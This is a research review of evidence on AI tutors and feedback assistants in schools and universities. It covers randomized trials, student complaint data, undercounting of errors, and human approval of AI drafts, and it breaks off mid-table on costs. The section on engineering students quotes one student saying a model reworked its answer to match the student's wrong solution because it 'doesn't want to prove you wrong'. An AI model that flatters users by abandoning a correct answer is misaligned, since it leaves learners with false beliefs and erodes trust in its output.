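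Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on a supervised written exam without AI. The analysis excluded another 277 enrolled students, for instance because they dropped out or the researchers flagged them for cheating. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

The trial shows that choosing suitable problems helped students who already had the chatbot. Because both groups had it, the trial does not show whether the chatbot itself helped. Chung and colleagues equate the gain to as much as six to nine months of schooling. The Hechinger Report calls this "an eye-catching claim" for an after-school course that lasted five months. Such conversions depend heavily on how much students normally learn in a year, so the gain of 0.15 SD is safer to compare with other trials.

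Gregory Kestin's physics trial at Harvard, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), produced the most impressive result described here. Students took two lessons in consecutive weeks. One group took the first lesson at home with an AI tutor while the other took it in class, and they swapped for the second. The class used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of mainly listening. A re-analysis with the same main title quotes the finding that the median gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class.

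The tutor was compared with active learning, which is a demanding comparison because active learning usually works better than ordinary lectures. But students took the test immediately after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered at the end of term. Kestin's team had also built the tutor for these particular lessons in 2023. Potkalitsky, in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, argues that the results of the strongest trials come from careful design, practice that closely matches the test, extra time and teachers' involvement. A school that buys a general-purpose tutor doesn't get most of these.

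*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested two ways to get students to use an assistant for an econometrics course in Chile in late 2025. Every student could use it throughout. Before the midterm, a random third received emails encouraging them to try it. Before the final, a newly drawn random half received emails about how to learn with it, which advised them to work step by step, ask for practice questions and check the answers.

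The encouragement emails raised use by 11 percentage points but did not improve midterm scores. The assistant may still have helped the students who used it. If it had raised each additional user's score by a sizable 0.3 SD, the average would have risen by only 0.11 × 0.3, or about 0.03 SD, which a trial with 303 students could not detect.

The advice emails raised final exam scores by 0.21 SD and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. The gain came from questions that required written reasoning, and the emails had no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions. But the share of students who reported using the assistant like a tutor rose by only 10 percentage points. If only those additional students had benefited, they would have gained an average of about 2.1 SD, which is nearly as implausible as the Maryland loss.

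The emails could also have helped students who already used the assistant as a tutor, or prompted others to practise more without it. If so, some of the gain came from good study advice instead of AI. The estimate is imprecise because the study had 289 students. A useful follow-up would send a third group the same advice about practice questions and checking answers, without mentioning the assistant.

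### How uptake limits the effect

The calculation for Maryland can also be reversed. If a very good tutor raised its users' scores by 0.3 SD, but only 15% of students used it, the average gain would be 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.045 SD. That would move a median student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Most trials would fail to detect a gain this small, and journalists would report that the tutor did not work.

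Uptake, the share of students who use an assistant when offered one, can look high even when students barely use the assistant. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Some grades, chosen at random, used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The others kept their usual lessons, which often included practice software without AI tutoring.

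Records from the second year show that 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the typical student sent no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

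Assignment to the programme raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and the estimate for students who took part for a full year was 0.14 SD. Oreopoulos and Low point out that earlier research found similar gains per hour from Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The exercises may therefore account for the whole improvement. To measure what Khanmigo adds, a trial would have to give Khan Academy to both groups and Khanmigo to only one.

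The programme may still be good value at about $15 per student per year, since human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. But a school may be paying mainly for structured practice.

Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for keen students who want to use it as a tutor. Many others don't ask for help, and a struggling student may not know what to ask. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* gives some reason to expect this to help. In that experiment, AI support after a mistake made students more likely to get the next attempt right, though they completed fewer questions. On a test a week later, the most encouraging gains came when the support was part of a system that required students to master each skill, but those gains were only marginally significant.

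Younger children use AI tutors even less. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues ran two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools (*Access is Not Enough*). K-12 Dive's *AI tutor access alone doesn’t equate to student gains, study says* reports that only 61% of students in one district and 53% in the other used it, although the schools had set aside time. Average use was 2.18 and 5.23 minutes a week. Having adults sit with the children increased use, but according to Oreopoulos and Low this did not raise achievement.

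Pupils made more use of Goblins, the mathematics tutor with a teacher-like avatar. Barshay reports that about 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Teachers decided which problems to assign and to whom. The half of pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

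The study was not a randomized trial, so this figure does not show that Goblins caused the gain. Pupils who solve more problems are probably more motivated, or have teachers who assign more work, and either could raise scores without the software. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomized trial. The uptake figure depends on how much use counts as uptake, since only 6% of pupils used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

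### Why the trials disagree

The trials tested different things, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

| Trial | What one group got | What the other group got | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Plain chatbot | No AI | Exam without AI | 17% lower |
| Turkey | Guarded tutor | No AI | Exam without AI | About the same |
| Maryland | Optional course assistant | The same or similar courses without it | Final course grade | −0.37 SD in matched courses |
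| 19 universities | AI that instructors designed | A one-term wait | Exams without AI | +0.32 SD |
| Taipei | Chatbot and adaptive problems | The same chatbot and fixed problems | Exam without AI | +0.15 SD |
| Harvard | AI lesson at home | Active-learning class | Test after the lesson | More than twice the gain |
| Chile | Advice on using an assistant | The same assistant without the advice | Final exam | +0.21 SD |
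| Tennessee | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Usual remedial lessons | District mathematics test | +0.06 to 0.08 SD |

The age of the model does not explain the pattern. The Turkish and Harvard experiments both date from the early GPT-4 period and had very different results. Students at Maryland and Middlebury used GPT-4o, and the estimated effects were again in opposite directions. None of these trials tested today's most capable models. Newer models would make fewer mistakes and might give better hints, but they would also be better at doing students' work for them.

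How students use the assistant is a more likely explanation. The best evidence comes from trials in Turkey and Chile, because each kept the underlying model the same. Bastani and colleagues changed what the chatbot in Turkey would reveal, and Gallegos changed the advice that students in Chile received. In both trials, the version that encouraged students to do more of the thinking led to better exam results. The Middlebury results are consistent with this, but Fischer and colleagues found that unrestricted access worked better, so restrictions may not always help.

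The Maryland and 19-university trials differ in many ways. Most Maryland instructors added a general assistant and left it on its default setting, while instructors in the other trial planned activities around AI. This probably affected how much students used it and for what. The trials also measured learning differently. Exams without AI measure what students can do alone, whereas final grades can include participation and homework. Comparing each class with its own past results also helps control for differences between instructors. Part of the gap between −0.37 and +0.32 SD may therefore come from these differences in measurement.

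The comparison group also matters, because finding no difference between AI feedback and remedial lessons would be a better result than finding no difference between AI feedback and no help. Small trials add noise. UMass Amherst reports that AI use made no measurable difference to exam scores in an economics course, but with 29 students in one section and 28 in the other, the comparison could easily have missed an effect of half a standard deviation.

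To find out which difference matters most, researchers would need to vary one at a time. A university could give every section the same assistant and exam, then randomly choose which instructors build the assistant into weekly exercises and which only post a link to it. If students in the first group did better on the exam, the way instructors used the assistant would be the likely cause.

### How much causal evidence exists

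Stanford's AI Hub for Education reviews studies that can separate the effect of AI from other causes, through random assignment or a comparably strong design. Its first review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found only 20 such studies among more than 800 papers. None of the 20 measured effects on students in American schools. Students usually did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it.

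The AI Hub for Education's November 2026 review counts 52 causal papers, including five new studies of student-facing tools in American schools. Its search covered papers through June 2026, before the Khanmigo trial, the Maryland trial and the trial across 19 universities were published. The reviewers think the evidence can guide school leaders but warn against applying it broadly across American schools. Five studies cannot cover every subject and grade, and a tutor that helps 13-year-olds with algebra may not help a 7-year-old learn to read.

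## Failures that users report

Trials measure an assistant's average effect on learning, so they can miss what went wrong for a particular student. Users' reports often describe these failures, such as when a tutor rejected a correct answer or kept repeating a hint that hadn't helped. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how many failures occur, because users don't report most of them.

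### Where reports come from

In-app ratings link an opinion to a specific reply, but few students give them. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) put like and dislike buttons next to comments on English essays by 1,899 university students. About half the students never opened the feedback. The others viewed 19,470 comments and rated about 3% of them. Asking more directly may increase the response rate. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) describes a tutor that invited students to rate its reply after each failed submission, with "misleading or wrong feedback" as the lowest option. Students gave a rating for about 38% of the sampled submissions.

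Surveys reach students who would never press a feedback button, but they rely on memory and usually miss students who have dropped out. In a study of a cybersecurity tutor, 16 of 309 participants said they had never used it, although the logs contained their conversations. Interviews can uncover the reasons behind a complaint, but researchers can rarely interview more than a few dozen people.

App reviews are plentiful but seldom identify the AI reply that caused the problem. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) cites an analysis of three million mobile app reviews in which 1.75% of reports of AI errors concerned hallucinations, or false and invented content. That analysis did not look at students separately. Direct complaints to a school can raise matters that no rating form covers, such as how long a company keeps recordings of a child's voice, but they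 come mostly from people with the time and confidence to complain.

### A semester with a cybersecurity tutor

In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) compared students' complaints with detailed logs. In spring 2025, they added a tutor built on GPT-4o to a cybersecurity course at Arizona State University. Students solve the course's challenges by finding a hidden string of text in a practice computer system. The tutor had access to a student's latest saved file and recent commands but not to solutions, and it was instructed to guide students with questions.

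Of the 720 students enrolled, 309 took part. They sent the tutor 142,526 messages in 25,261 conversations about 383 challenges. At the end of the semester, 293 of them answered survey questions about the tutor, including five open questions. Two researchers coded the answers to the open questions by topic.

| Complaint | Mentions across five questions | Students who gave it as a reason for stopping or cutting back | Possible share of the 293 students |
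|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on harder challenges | 151 | 77 | 26% to 52% |
| Repetitive | 98 | 28 | 10% to 33% |
| Wrong or misleading | 83 | 20 | 7% to 28% |
| Vague | 40 | 9 | 3% to 14% |

The figure of 151 is the number of mentions, not students. The mentions come from up to 1,465 answers (293 students × 5 questions), and a student who made the same complaint in every answer would count five times. The last column gives the range for how many students made each complaint. The minimum is the number who gave it as a reason for using the tutor less, and the maximum is the number of mentions.

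The researchers did not check the tutor's replies for accuracy, so the complaints do not measure how often it was wrong. When students mentioned a specific task, they described the tutor as helpful 258 times and unhelpful 174 times. However, only 40.6% agreed that they could trust its information, and 57.3% said they had stopped using it or cut back.

The logs fit the complaint about harder challenges. The share of participants who used the tutor fell from 87% in the sixth of nine modules to 59% in the last. The number of conversations fell from 4,124 in the fifth module to 922 in the ninth, partly because the fifth module had three times as many challenges. Conversations per challenge fell from about 63 to 44.

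Performance data are harder to interpret. Students completed the challenge in 99% of conversations in the first module and 80.4% in the last, but harder challenges would lower completion even with an excellent tutor. Students who had at least two conversations in a module earned about the same grade for it as those who had one or none (estimated difference 0.2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.1). Struggling students may have used the tutor more, which could hide any benefit it had.

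The logs also contain repetitive exchanges similar to those users complained about. In about 24% of conversations, students tended to paste in code or error messages and leave the tutor to find the problem. One student sent nine such messages about a firewall. Tompkins and colleagues classified the students' messages, not the tutor's replies, so it is unclear how often the tutor repeated itself and how often students ignored its advice.

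The complaints do not seem to come from students using the tutor poorly. Students who asked more focused questions did not rate it more useful, and they trusted it less. They may have been better at spotting its mistakes, though the study did not test this.

To check for vagueness directly, the researchers read the tutor's last reply in 379 conversations and judged 10% of those replies generic. The share was 17% when the student had just supplied information, such as pasted code, even though a specific reply should have been easiest to write then.

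### What engineering students noticed

Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University to describe hallucinations they had seen in language models. They worded the question as if every student had seen some, so the answers can't be used to estimate how common hallucinations are. The answers are also about language models in general, not a feedback assistant that has the course's solutions.

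The students made 87 comments about specific problems. Nearly a quarter were about wrong or invented citations, and invented facts were the next most common problem. Other comments described false confidence, such as code that looked right but did not work. Some students got stuck in a loop where the model suggested a fix that failed, then returned to its first suggestion. One student gave a model a wrong solution and said it reworked its answer to match because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong".

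About 14% of the comments were about incomplete, too general or irrelevant replies. These faults are not false statements, so a school that asks students to report hallucinations should expect other complaints too.

Students also explained how they recognized a hallucination. In 54% of the relevant comments, they relied on their impression of the reply, for example that it seemed illogical. The other 46% described a check. Most of these checks involved consulting another source, such as lecture slides, or running the code. But 30% relied on the same model, for instance by asking how confident it was or by asking it again, which won't expose an error that the model makes every time.

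Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that citation errors top the list because citations are easy to check. Anyone can search for a cited paper and discover that it doesn't exist, but finding a flaw in a derivation requires knowing the subject. The list therefore ranks the errors that students catch, which may differ from the errors that models make most often.

### Mistakes in a circuit tutor and a human tutor

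*WIP* describes a circuit-analysis tutor whose designers asked students after each problem whether its feedback was useful. Of the 66 responses during the first homework assignment, 60 called the feedback helpful, four came from students who already knew what it told them, and one reported errors. The researchers classified the remaining response as "Other", though it was about a correct answer that the tutor had rejected. Counting it as an error raises the rate of reported errors from 1.5% to 3%.

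The wording of the question probably matters more than the category. A student who believed a false explanation would have called it useful.

In the November 2026 study *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, the same researcher wrote every reply for a tutor labelled human and a tutor labelled AI. Students reported five mistakes under each label, including rejected correct answers, misunderstood questions and problems that were too easy. One student blamed a mistake about text strings on AI forgetfulness, though a person had made it. Since a person wrote all the replies, the equal counts don't show that AI tutors are as accurate as people. They suggest that the AI label did not make these 27 students more likely to report mistakes, but ten reports are too few to rule out a modest difference.

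### Parents and teachers on reading tutors

Young children seldom report failures themselves, so adults who watch them read are an important source. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026) describes the experience of Wendy Graham, a parent and high-school history teacher in Las Cruces, New Mexico. When her daughter stumbled over the word "usually," the AI reading tutor Amira had her repeat the word and spend time on its definition. According to Graham, the child knew what the word meant and only had trouble sounding it out. Graham's son refused to use the program.

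An evaluator could test the parent's account of Amira misdiagnosing a reading error by having several children misread words they can already define, then checking whether the tutor helps with the sounds. One account can't show how often Amira makes this mistake, and Amira's chief executive says many independent studies have found the program effective.

Other parents in New Mexico complained about privacy because Amira records children's voices. They wanted to know how long the company kept the recordings and what it did with them. Amira says it does not use the recordings commercially. The Las Cruces district disabled recording, offered a paper assessment and said it would stop using the tutoring program. Even a thorough review of the tutor's replies would not have revealed this problem.

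### Why reports undercount errors

A school receives a report only if the assistant makes an error and a student notices it and takes the trouble to report it. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 comments with a 7% error rate, about the rate in Munich, and students notice 30% of the errors and report 10% of those they notice. The school would then receive about two reports for 70 errors.

- Errors: 1,000 × 0.07 = 70
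- Errors noticed: 70 × 0.30 = 21
- Errors reported: 21 × 0.10 ≈ 2

The school gets about two reports per 1,000 comments and never hears about the other 68 errors. It would get the same number of reports from an assistant that made only seven errors per 1,000 comments if students noticed 60% of them and reported half of the ones they noticed. The school therefore can't tell from the number of reports alone whether the assistant is good or poor.

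In the essay-feedback trial, students viewed 19,470 comments and reported 20 as wrong. Experienced teachers checked a sample and found that 4% to 8% of comments were factually incorrect, depending on which of three systems had produced them. If those rates hold for all the comments students viewed, about 780 to 1,560 were wrong, and students reported roughly one in every 40 to 80 of these errors, a slightly lower share than in the invented example.

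A fall in reports can be misleading too. Suppose 20 of the 70 errors are obvious and students notice 80% of them, while the other 50 are subtle and students notice 10%. They notice 21 errors, as before. If the vendor fixes all the obvious errors, students notice only five, and reports fall by about three-quarters. But errors have fallen by only 29%, and those that remain are the hardest for students to catch.

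Students miss many errors even when they have good reason to look for them. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants had a textbook, internet access, a report button under every reply and a small bonus for reporting problems. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025) reports that they had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Participants whose chatbot had planted errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot had none.

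### Why weaker students may notice least

A student who thinks that 2(x − 3) equals 2x − 3 will not notice the mistake in feedback that approves it. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to receive mathematics feedback with different error rates, or no feedback. They found that learners who began with more knowledge were better at recognizing faulty feedback.

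Steinbach and colleagues also found that people who received faulty feedback every time learned more than those who received none. They suggest that these learners detected the errors and thought harder about the problems. The group whose feedback was faulty half the time had no significant advantage. Learners may be less alert to occasional errors than to constant ones, and a school's assistant is much more likely to make occasional errors.

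Weaker students may also receive more errors. In Munich, about 11% of comments on wrong answers were faulty, compared with 2.6% of comments on right answers. If students noticed 15% of the errors in comments on wrong answers and 60% of those in comments on right answers, they would notice about 16 errors per 1,000 comments in both cases, even though the comments on wrong answers contained more than four times as many. A school that compared the number of reports would conclude that the assistant served weaker and stronger students equally well.

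User reports are likely to contain too many false rejections and too few false approvals. Students have a reason to object when the assistant rejects a correct answer, but they will probably be pleased and move on when it accepts a wrong one.

User reports may also underrepresent other groups. In the statistics experiment, participants with less chatbot experience and those whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors.

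### Complaints about good teaching

Some complaints are about intended behavior. For example, a tutor that withholds an answer will annoy a student who wants to finish an assignment. If a school treated every such complaint as a failure, it would end up with a tutor that gives students the answers whenever they ask.

Students in the study of human and AI labels disagreed about the tutor's approach of starting with general hints and giving more specific ones only if those didn't help. In 11 cases students praised this because it let them work things out, but in seven they found the feedback vague, repetitive or hard to use. Five students complained about strict marking of ambiguous wording, which one called "nitpicky", although precise wording was part of the exercise.

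Reviewers often can't tell from a complaint alone whether it is justified. One cybersecurity student asked "can you just give me the answer?" after sending 13 messages about a bug. The student may have been trying to avoid the work, or the hints may have failed. A reviewer should read the whole conversation to check what the student had tried and whether the hints changed in response. If the tutor kept giving a hint that had already failed, the complaint is justified even if the policy of withholding answers is sound.

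### How to use reports well

A school needs to review exchanges that nobody complained about, even where standards require a complaints procedure. A random sample gives an error rate that doesn't depend on what students notice. If 1% of exchanges contained a serious failure, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. Staff can also search for conversations in which a student repeats a question or writes "it's not working". This search will find more failures per hour, but staff should leave its results out of the estimated rate because it deliberately selects bad conversations.

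Sampling conversations can find failures that students can't recognize. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations between users and 35 chatbots set up by university educators. A model judge, calibrated against human ratings, compared each conversation with the educator's instructions. In 53.8% of conversations the chatbot skipped a required step, and in 37.1% it overloaded the user with information or questions. Only 10.1% contained incorrect content. Users generally don't see the instructions, so they are unlikely to report a skipped step.

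The researchers then wrote additional instructions for the chatbots to address the six most common failures and tested them with 200 college students, half of whom used the original chatbots. Conversations averaged 0.49 of these failures with the added instructions, compared with 1.41 without them. The test measured the quality of the conversations, not learning, but it shows that reviewing ordinary use can lead to fixes.

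Staff should sort confirmed failures by the harm they could do, because the number of complaints partly reflects how easy a failure is to notice.

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A pupil mentions self-harm and the assistant continues with the homework | Contact the pupil immediately and consider suspending the assistant |
| High | The assistant teaches a false rule about brackets | Find and correct every comment that contains the rule |
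| Moderate | The tutor repeats a hint that has already failed | Change its instructions and check similar conversations |
| Low | A student finds the praise artificial | Review with other comments on tone |

Staff can then turn each confirmed failure into a test that they run before every update. For the circuit tutor, a test could submit the reference answer and require the tutor to accept it. The test should include a few variants of the problem and several runs.

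Researchers at the University of Wollongong did something similar with SmartTest, a tutor originally built on GPT-4. They repeated exchanges in which it had given students poor feedback, this time using newer models, including GPT-4.5. The newer models did not consistently do better, and some of their replies were worse. Testing only old failures would still miss anything an update breaks, so staff should add exchanges the current assistant handles well.

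## Human review before feedback reaches students

Complaints and spot checks reveal errors after students have read them. A teacher who checks a comment before sending it can keep an error from reaching the student, but only if the teacher notices it.

### Three ways to arrange review

An institution can have a person approve every message before it is sent, have a person read a sample afterwards, or use no human review.

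| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every message | Any error the reviewer notices, before the student reads it | Errors that look right to the reviewer |
| A person samples messages afterwards | Errors that recur, and the overall error rate | Most one-off failures |
| Nobody reviews | Only what filters block or students report | Fluent false explanations |

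Checking a random sample of comments works well for finding recurring errors. In Munich, GPT-4 used the wrong table in 34 comments on quartiles. A reviewer who read a random 5% of all comments would have had an 83% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.95³⁴). If the mistake had occurred only once, the chance would have been 5%. A school therefore can't rely on sampling to find one pupil's disclosure of self-harm.

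Software can also select what people review. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) proposes that a grading system flag uncertain, inconsistent or incomplete cases for a person. Reviewers would still need to check a random sample to find mistakes that the model makes every time.

### FeedbackWriter in an economics course

Xinyi Lu and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a system in which teaching assistants approve every comment before students see it. The test ran in early 2025 in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes the system, FeedbackWriter. For each of about 35 rubric items per essay, it shows the teaching assistant GPT-4o's assessment, the sentences it is based on, a draft comment and a stock comment from earlier semesters. Teaching assistants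 can keep, edit or discard any of this material. The box for the final comment starts empty, so students see only what a teaching assistant chooses to put there.

Students wrote two essays and revised each one after feedback. The researchers randomly chose which teaching assistants would use FeedbackWriter for the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. For each essay, the assistants without FeedbackWriter had the same screen, rubric and stock comments, but no AI suggestions.

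Revised essays scored about 5 percentage points higher with AI-assisted feedback, or roughly two more rubric items. The effect was 0.50 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile. The feedback was also longer, averaging 286 words per essay instead of 157.

However, GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same process that produced the judgements in FeedbackWriter. Students who followed its suggestions may therefore have been revising to suit the marker. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of the model's judgements. This agreement is fairly reassuring about the scores in general, but it doesn't show that a human marker would have found the same gain.

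Better revisions also do not necessarily mean lasting learning. The day after the final draft was due, students could take an optional test on the same economics material. They averaged 59% after AI-assisted feedback and 56% after human feedback, and the researchers found no significant difference after adjusting for other factors. A final draft score 5 points higher was associated with a test score only about half a point higher. Michigan Engineering's announcement, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, nevertheless includes the claim that such tools can "improve learning outcomes".

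Teaching assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's rubric judgements. They also improved comments that contained no error. One student had written "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption", and might have thought they had already answered the AI's general question, so the teaching assistant added "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood a central concept, teaching assistants replaced several detailed comments with a single broader one.

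### LearnLM in UK secondary schools

Google and Eedi, which runs an online mathematics platform, had human tutors approve every message that the AI model LearnLM drafted in live tutoring chats. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes their seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. After a wrong answer, 91 of the pupils got a pre-written hint. The other 74 entered a chat, and the platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or supervised LearnLM. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had to revise each of LearnLM's drafts until they would be happy to send it as their own.

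| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original answer | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered the original or a similar question correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring worked much better than hints for correcting mistakes. On the next topic, supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative. Pupils also answered the next-topic question on the same day as the tutoring. In *Launched*, an announcement of a second trial, Eedi describes these findings as "signposts, not conclusions".

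Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Including drafts where they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji, raises the share to 76.4%. The researchers report no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of drafts.

That error rate is probably too low, because the review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. It would have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved without changes. The review found five errors in those 926 drafts (0.5%), and the number in the other 2,691 is unknown.

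The five errors also show that a small edit can matter. In a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, a tutor changed a 2 to a 3. Because the edit changed only one character, the draft counts among the 76.4% that needed little or no change.

### Whether AI drafts lead staff to give more feedback

Giving feedback was part of the job at Michigan, but in many courses it is optional, and busy staff give a mark without a comment. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Romina Mahinpei and colleagues studied one such course, a machine learning course at Princeton in autumn 2025. Eleven teaching assistants marked 2,828 answers from 88 students. For a random half of the answers, the software showed them an AI-drafted comment after they had decided on a mark. They could use, edit or ignore the draft.

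The drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points, to about a third. Students rated comments equally useful whether or not the teaching assistant had seen a draft (3.48 and 3.47 out of 5). The researchers did not measure whether students learned more.

The AI drafts did not make writing detectably faster per character. In interviews, teaching assistants said the drafts helped them put into words a problem they had already noticed. But they still had to check and adapt the text, and their enthusiasm faded. They used the draft in 60% of their comments on the first assignment and 34% on the last, and they also commented less often, with or without drafts. AI drafts can help staff start writing, but a department that wants feedback all term probably also has to give them time for it.

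### Why approval rates are weak evidence of reliability

An approval rate depends on the reviewer as well as the drafts, so it doesn't measure accuracy, although vendors may quote it as if it did. For example, if two reviewers each check 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain errors, they may still approve different numbers of drafts.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 90 | 10 |
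| Sound drafts edited for style | 50 | 130 |
| Approval rate | 86% | 86% |
| Errors that reach students | 10 | 90 |

Both reviewers approve 86% of the drafts, but the hurried one lets through nine times as many errors. In the LearnLM trial, 44.3% of edits changed the pace of the conversation, often to let a pupil who had the right answer move on, and another 19.5% changed the tone. We can therefore learn little about a draft's accuracy from most edits, or from the absence of an edit.

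The FeedbackWriter figures suggest that reviewers miss errors. If the expert was right and the 60 essays were typical, the AI got 15.4% of rubric judgements wrong, while teaching assistants reversed 11.3%. Even if every reversal was a correction, the teaching assistants left more than a quarter of the errors uncorrected. This is a rough estimate, because experts make mistakes too. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two human graders of the same computer vision exam differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35.

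Approval rates also depend on how much the reviewer approves at once.

| System | What the reviewer judged | Kept unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| FeedbackWriter | One rubric item | 88.7% |
| LearnLM | One chat message | 74.4% |
| PyEvalAI | The score and comment for a whole solution | 57.8% |

*PyEvalAI* (2025) describes an assistant that marks programming notebooks. Its figure comes from tutors' checks of 277 whole solutions, while FeedbackWriter's 88.7% approval rate is for individual rubric items, so it is unfair to rank PyEvalAI as the least reliable of these systems, even though its figure makes it look that way. If approvals were independent, only about 1.5% of essays with 35 rubric items would get through FeedbackWriter without a reversal (0.887³⁵).

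Reviewers at Michigan, at Princeton and in the LearnLM trial also knew that researchers were studying them. They may have checked more carefully than a teacher with 90 comments to approve in one evening. If so, the teacher could approve a larger share of comments than they did and miss more errors.

### Automation bias among teachers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in aviation and monitoring in which people overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice. A teacher might miss an algebra mistake because the AI didn't mention it, or accept the AI's rejection of a valid method. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so figures for pilots don't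 transfer directly to teachers.

These studies give only indirect evidence about teachers. At Princeton, graduate teaching assistants used the AI draft in 82% of their comments, compared with 41% for undergraduates, even though the graduates rated the drafts less useful (2.79 out of 5, compared with 3.25). The graduates' final comments were also closer to the drafts' wording. This may be automation bias, or the graduates may have judged that a mediocre draft was good enough.

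*AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 273 trainee teachers each received feedback on a learning goal from an expert, a peer or a language model. The trainees were poor at guessing the source, and their guesses were related to the length of the message, not its quality. They rated AI feedback more highly when they thought a person had written it. But when they revised the goal, how much of the feedback they used depended on its quality. This is mildly encouraging for human review, but the experiment did not test whether the trainees could catch errors.

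Reviewers can reduce the risk by judging the student's work before they see the AI's output. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review, suggests withholding the AI's decision until the end, and the Princeton team showed teaching assistants the drafts only after marking. For 3.9% of the answers with drafts, teaching assistants said they would reconsider the mark after reading the draft. Some had missed a real mistake in the student's work. Others may have doubted a correct mark because of the draft, but the researchers did not check how often this happened.

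Michigan's teaching assistants said they also judged items themselves before looking at the AI's verdict. They found the AI too strict more often than too lenient, and preferred it that way. One explained that if the AI wrongly passed an item, "I might skip over something". Reviewers may therefore be worst at catching false approvals, which students are also unlikely to report.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

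A direct way to measure review is to plant known errors among the drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. A school could do this in five steps:

1. A subject teacher takes 40 sound drafts and adds one error to each, covering false approvals, false rejections, misplaced errors and false explanations.
2. Staff mix these into several hundred ordinary drafts over a few weeks, including some at the end of long sessions.
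3. Reviewers know that tests occur, but not when.
4. The software holds back every planted draft, so that no student receives one that a reviewer has approved.
5. Staff count a catch only if the reviewer corrects the error, since changing an emoji in the same draft is not a catch.

If reviewers catch 30 of the 40, their catch rate is 75%, though with so few drafts the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%. If 7% of comments contain an error, as in Munich, about 1.75% of all comments would still reach students with an error (0.07 × 0.25). The school should also count how often reviewers change drafts that were already sound, because a reviewer who rewrote every draft would catch every error, but the assistant would save no work.

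Reviewers who catch few of the AI's errors may be trusting it too much, which is called automation bias, or they may not know the material. To tell which, the school could give half the reviewers the student's work with the AI's wrong verdict and the other half the work alone. If the reviewers who saw the verdict made the AI's mistake more often than the others, the verdict had misled them.

### The cost of review

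After their trial, Google and Eedi made a rough estimate of costs, with six people tutoring and six other tutors playing pupils. Supervised sessions took longer than those tutors handled alone (5.1 minutes compared with 3.9), but tutors could manage more of them at once (3.5 compared with 2.3), so they completed about 41 an hour instead of 35. The table uses these estimates, with an hourly rate of £35.29, and adds a figure for sampling that assumes a reviewer needs two minutes to read a finished session.

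| Arrangement | Cost per session |
|---|---|
| Human tutor alone | £1.00 |
| Tutor approves every AI message | £0.86 |
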